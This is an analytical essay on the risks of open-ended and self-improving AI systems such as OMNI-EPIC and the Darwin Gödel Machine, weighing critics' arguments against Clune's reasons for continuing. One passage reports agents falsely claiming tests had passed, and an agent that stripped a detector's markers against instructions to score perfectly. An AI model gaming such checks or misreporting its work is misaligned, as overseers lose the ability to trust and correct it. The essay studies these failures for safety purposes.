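OMNI-EPIC avoids the most obvious of these dangers. Its agents do not compete to survive, and the model is prompted to propose harmless tasks. But an agent could still learn harmful behavior from a harmless task, because it learns whatever the generated code rewards, and that code may not match the task's description. An agent could also use skills from harmless tasks to do harm.

Ecoffet and colleagues explain why such gaps are hard to close. They distinguish three levels in an open-ended search: what the designer hopes for, what the algorithm rewards, and what the resulting agents pursue. In ordinary machine learning, the designer tries to translate those hopes directly into rewards. In an open-ended search, the choice of rewards is more of a guess about which pressures will eventually produce something good. The resulting agents may also pursue something other than what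 was rewarded, just as evolution selected for survival and reproduction but produced people who use birth control.

Ecoffet and colleagues see both risk and hope in this example. They credit much of what people value, including justice and intellectual life, to humanity's escape from evolution's incentives. Most safety research tries to keep an AI's goals tied to those its designers chose, but this example suggests that some drift might be desirable. That is a reason for hope only if the drift goes in a good direction, and they leave open whether it would.

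They call the problem a tension between creativity and control. A society that lets scientists share everything freely will innovate quickly but may also spread weapons, while one that dictates every project may discover little. They suggest experiments to test how far designers can steer an open-ended system. One is to copy a search partway through, continue the copies with different random choices and see how far they diverge. Another is to test whether a search can find many new behaviours without ever trying a forbidden one, such as crashing into a wall. Beyond proposing experiments like these, they make few confident recommendations.

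Work on the Darwin Gödel Machine has since produced a small example of losing control. The system's language model sometimes falsely reported using a tool, for instance by saying that software tests had passed when it had run none. Zhang, Hu and colleagues set the system to fix this, and scored its agents with a detector that relied on special markers in the record of real tool use. One agent made real progress and scored 1.67 out of 2. Another got a perfect score after two modifications by removing the markers, against instructions, so the detector could not catch false reports. This happened even though the researchers had hidden the detector's code from the agents, and such cheating was more frequent when the code was visible. The researchers caught it by reading the agents' changes, which would be much harder with thousands of agents or more complicated code.

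Faldor and colleagues propose that a future version of OMNI-EPIC could install and modify any existing simulator or write a new one. At present OMNI-EPIC trains only a simulated robot, which can hardly hurt anyone. But a program that installs and rewrites software acts on a real computer, even if the robots it trains are simulated. The future version would need at least the sandbox and the record of changes that the Darwin Gödel Machine had.

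### The case against, and Clune's reasons

Sheth and colleagues make the fullest case for caution, in a position paper for the 2026 machine-learning conference ICML. They start from a definition of novelty. Let M be what an observer understands at time t, A(t′) something the system produces later, and L the observer's error in predicting it. The system keeps producing novelty if, for every t′, there is a still later time t* such that

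expected L(M, A(t′)) < expected L(M, A(t*)).

However well observers understand the system today, it will eventually make something harder to predict than any given earlier product. Passing a safety test today may therefore be weak evidence about what the system makes next year, so testing has to continue for as long as the system runs.

The argument shows that open-ended systems necessarily produce surprises, but not that those surprises are harmful. A system that produced ever stranger obstacle courses would fit the definition of open-endedness without endangering anyone. The danger depends on what the system's products can affect, so OMNI-EPIC's proposed access to other software matters more than its creativity.

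Sheth and colleagues also doubt models of interestingness. They warn that if a model's judgements of what is interesting differ from human values, the system may produce things that are new but misleading or repetitive, and people may mistake them for progress. This worry is reasonable, because comparisons of models' judgements with people's have had mixed results.

Their claim that no system can maximise safety, speed and novelty together has weaker support. The main example is OpenClaw, an AI agent that reportedly gained 300,000 users within 60 days, while an audit found 512 vulnerabilities in its registry of add-on skills. This shows that one product grew faster than its security, but doesn't establish that every open-ended system faces the same trade-off. They ask for limits on how far each new product may depart from known safe ones, oversight that adapts as the system changes, and compulsory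 audits of capable systems. How much they want to slow development is unclear. In one passage they say the risks must be addressed before further development, and in another they deny wanting broad constraints on it.

Other critics doubt that the plan will work soon. Zitong Yang, who wrote a doctoral thesis on self-improving AI, told Schlak that the main obstacle is verification. An AI that cannot tell whether its latest change is good may stall after one round. GPT-4's test for OMNI's potato task, which an agent could pass without using the knife, is a small example of this problem.

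In *Why I work on self-improving AI despite the risks*, Clune says he has lost sleep over the question and gives three reasons for continuing. He expects the benefits, such as cures for diseases and an end to poverty, to outweigh the harms. He believes people will build self-improving AI whatever he does, so he would rather help make it safe. And he thinks open-ended methods can improve safety. Rainbow Teaming, for example, automatically searches for many different prompts that make a language model misbehave, so developers can fix the weaknesses.

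The third reason has the most evidence behind it, and Sheth and colleagues agree that open-ended methods can make models more robust. But it supports using these methods to test AI, which doesn't require building AI that improves itself. The second reason has a similar gap, because even if self-improving AI is inevitable, its timing may not be. A well-funded company devoted to building it could make it arrive sooner and leave less time for safety research.

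Clune promises to put safety and alignment first at Recursive and to expand that work "as needed" as the technology becomes more powerful. He names no tests, limits or outside reviewers for deciding when more is needed. This is a serious omission because he warned in 2019 that the decisive advance could come suddenly. If it does, safety work that grows in step with the technology may come too late.
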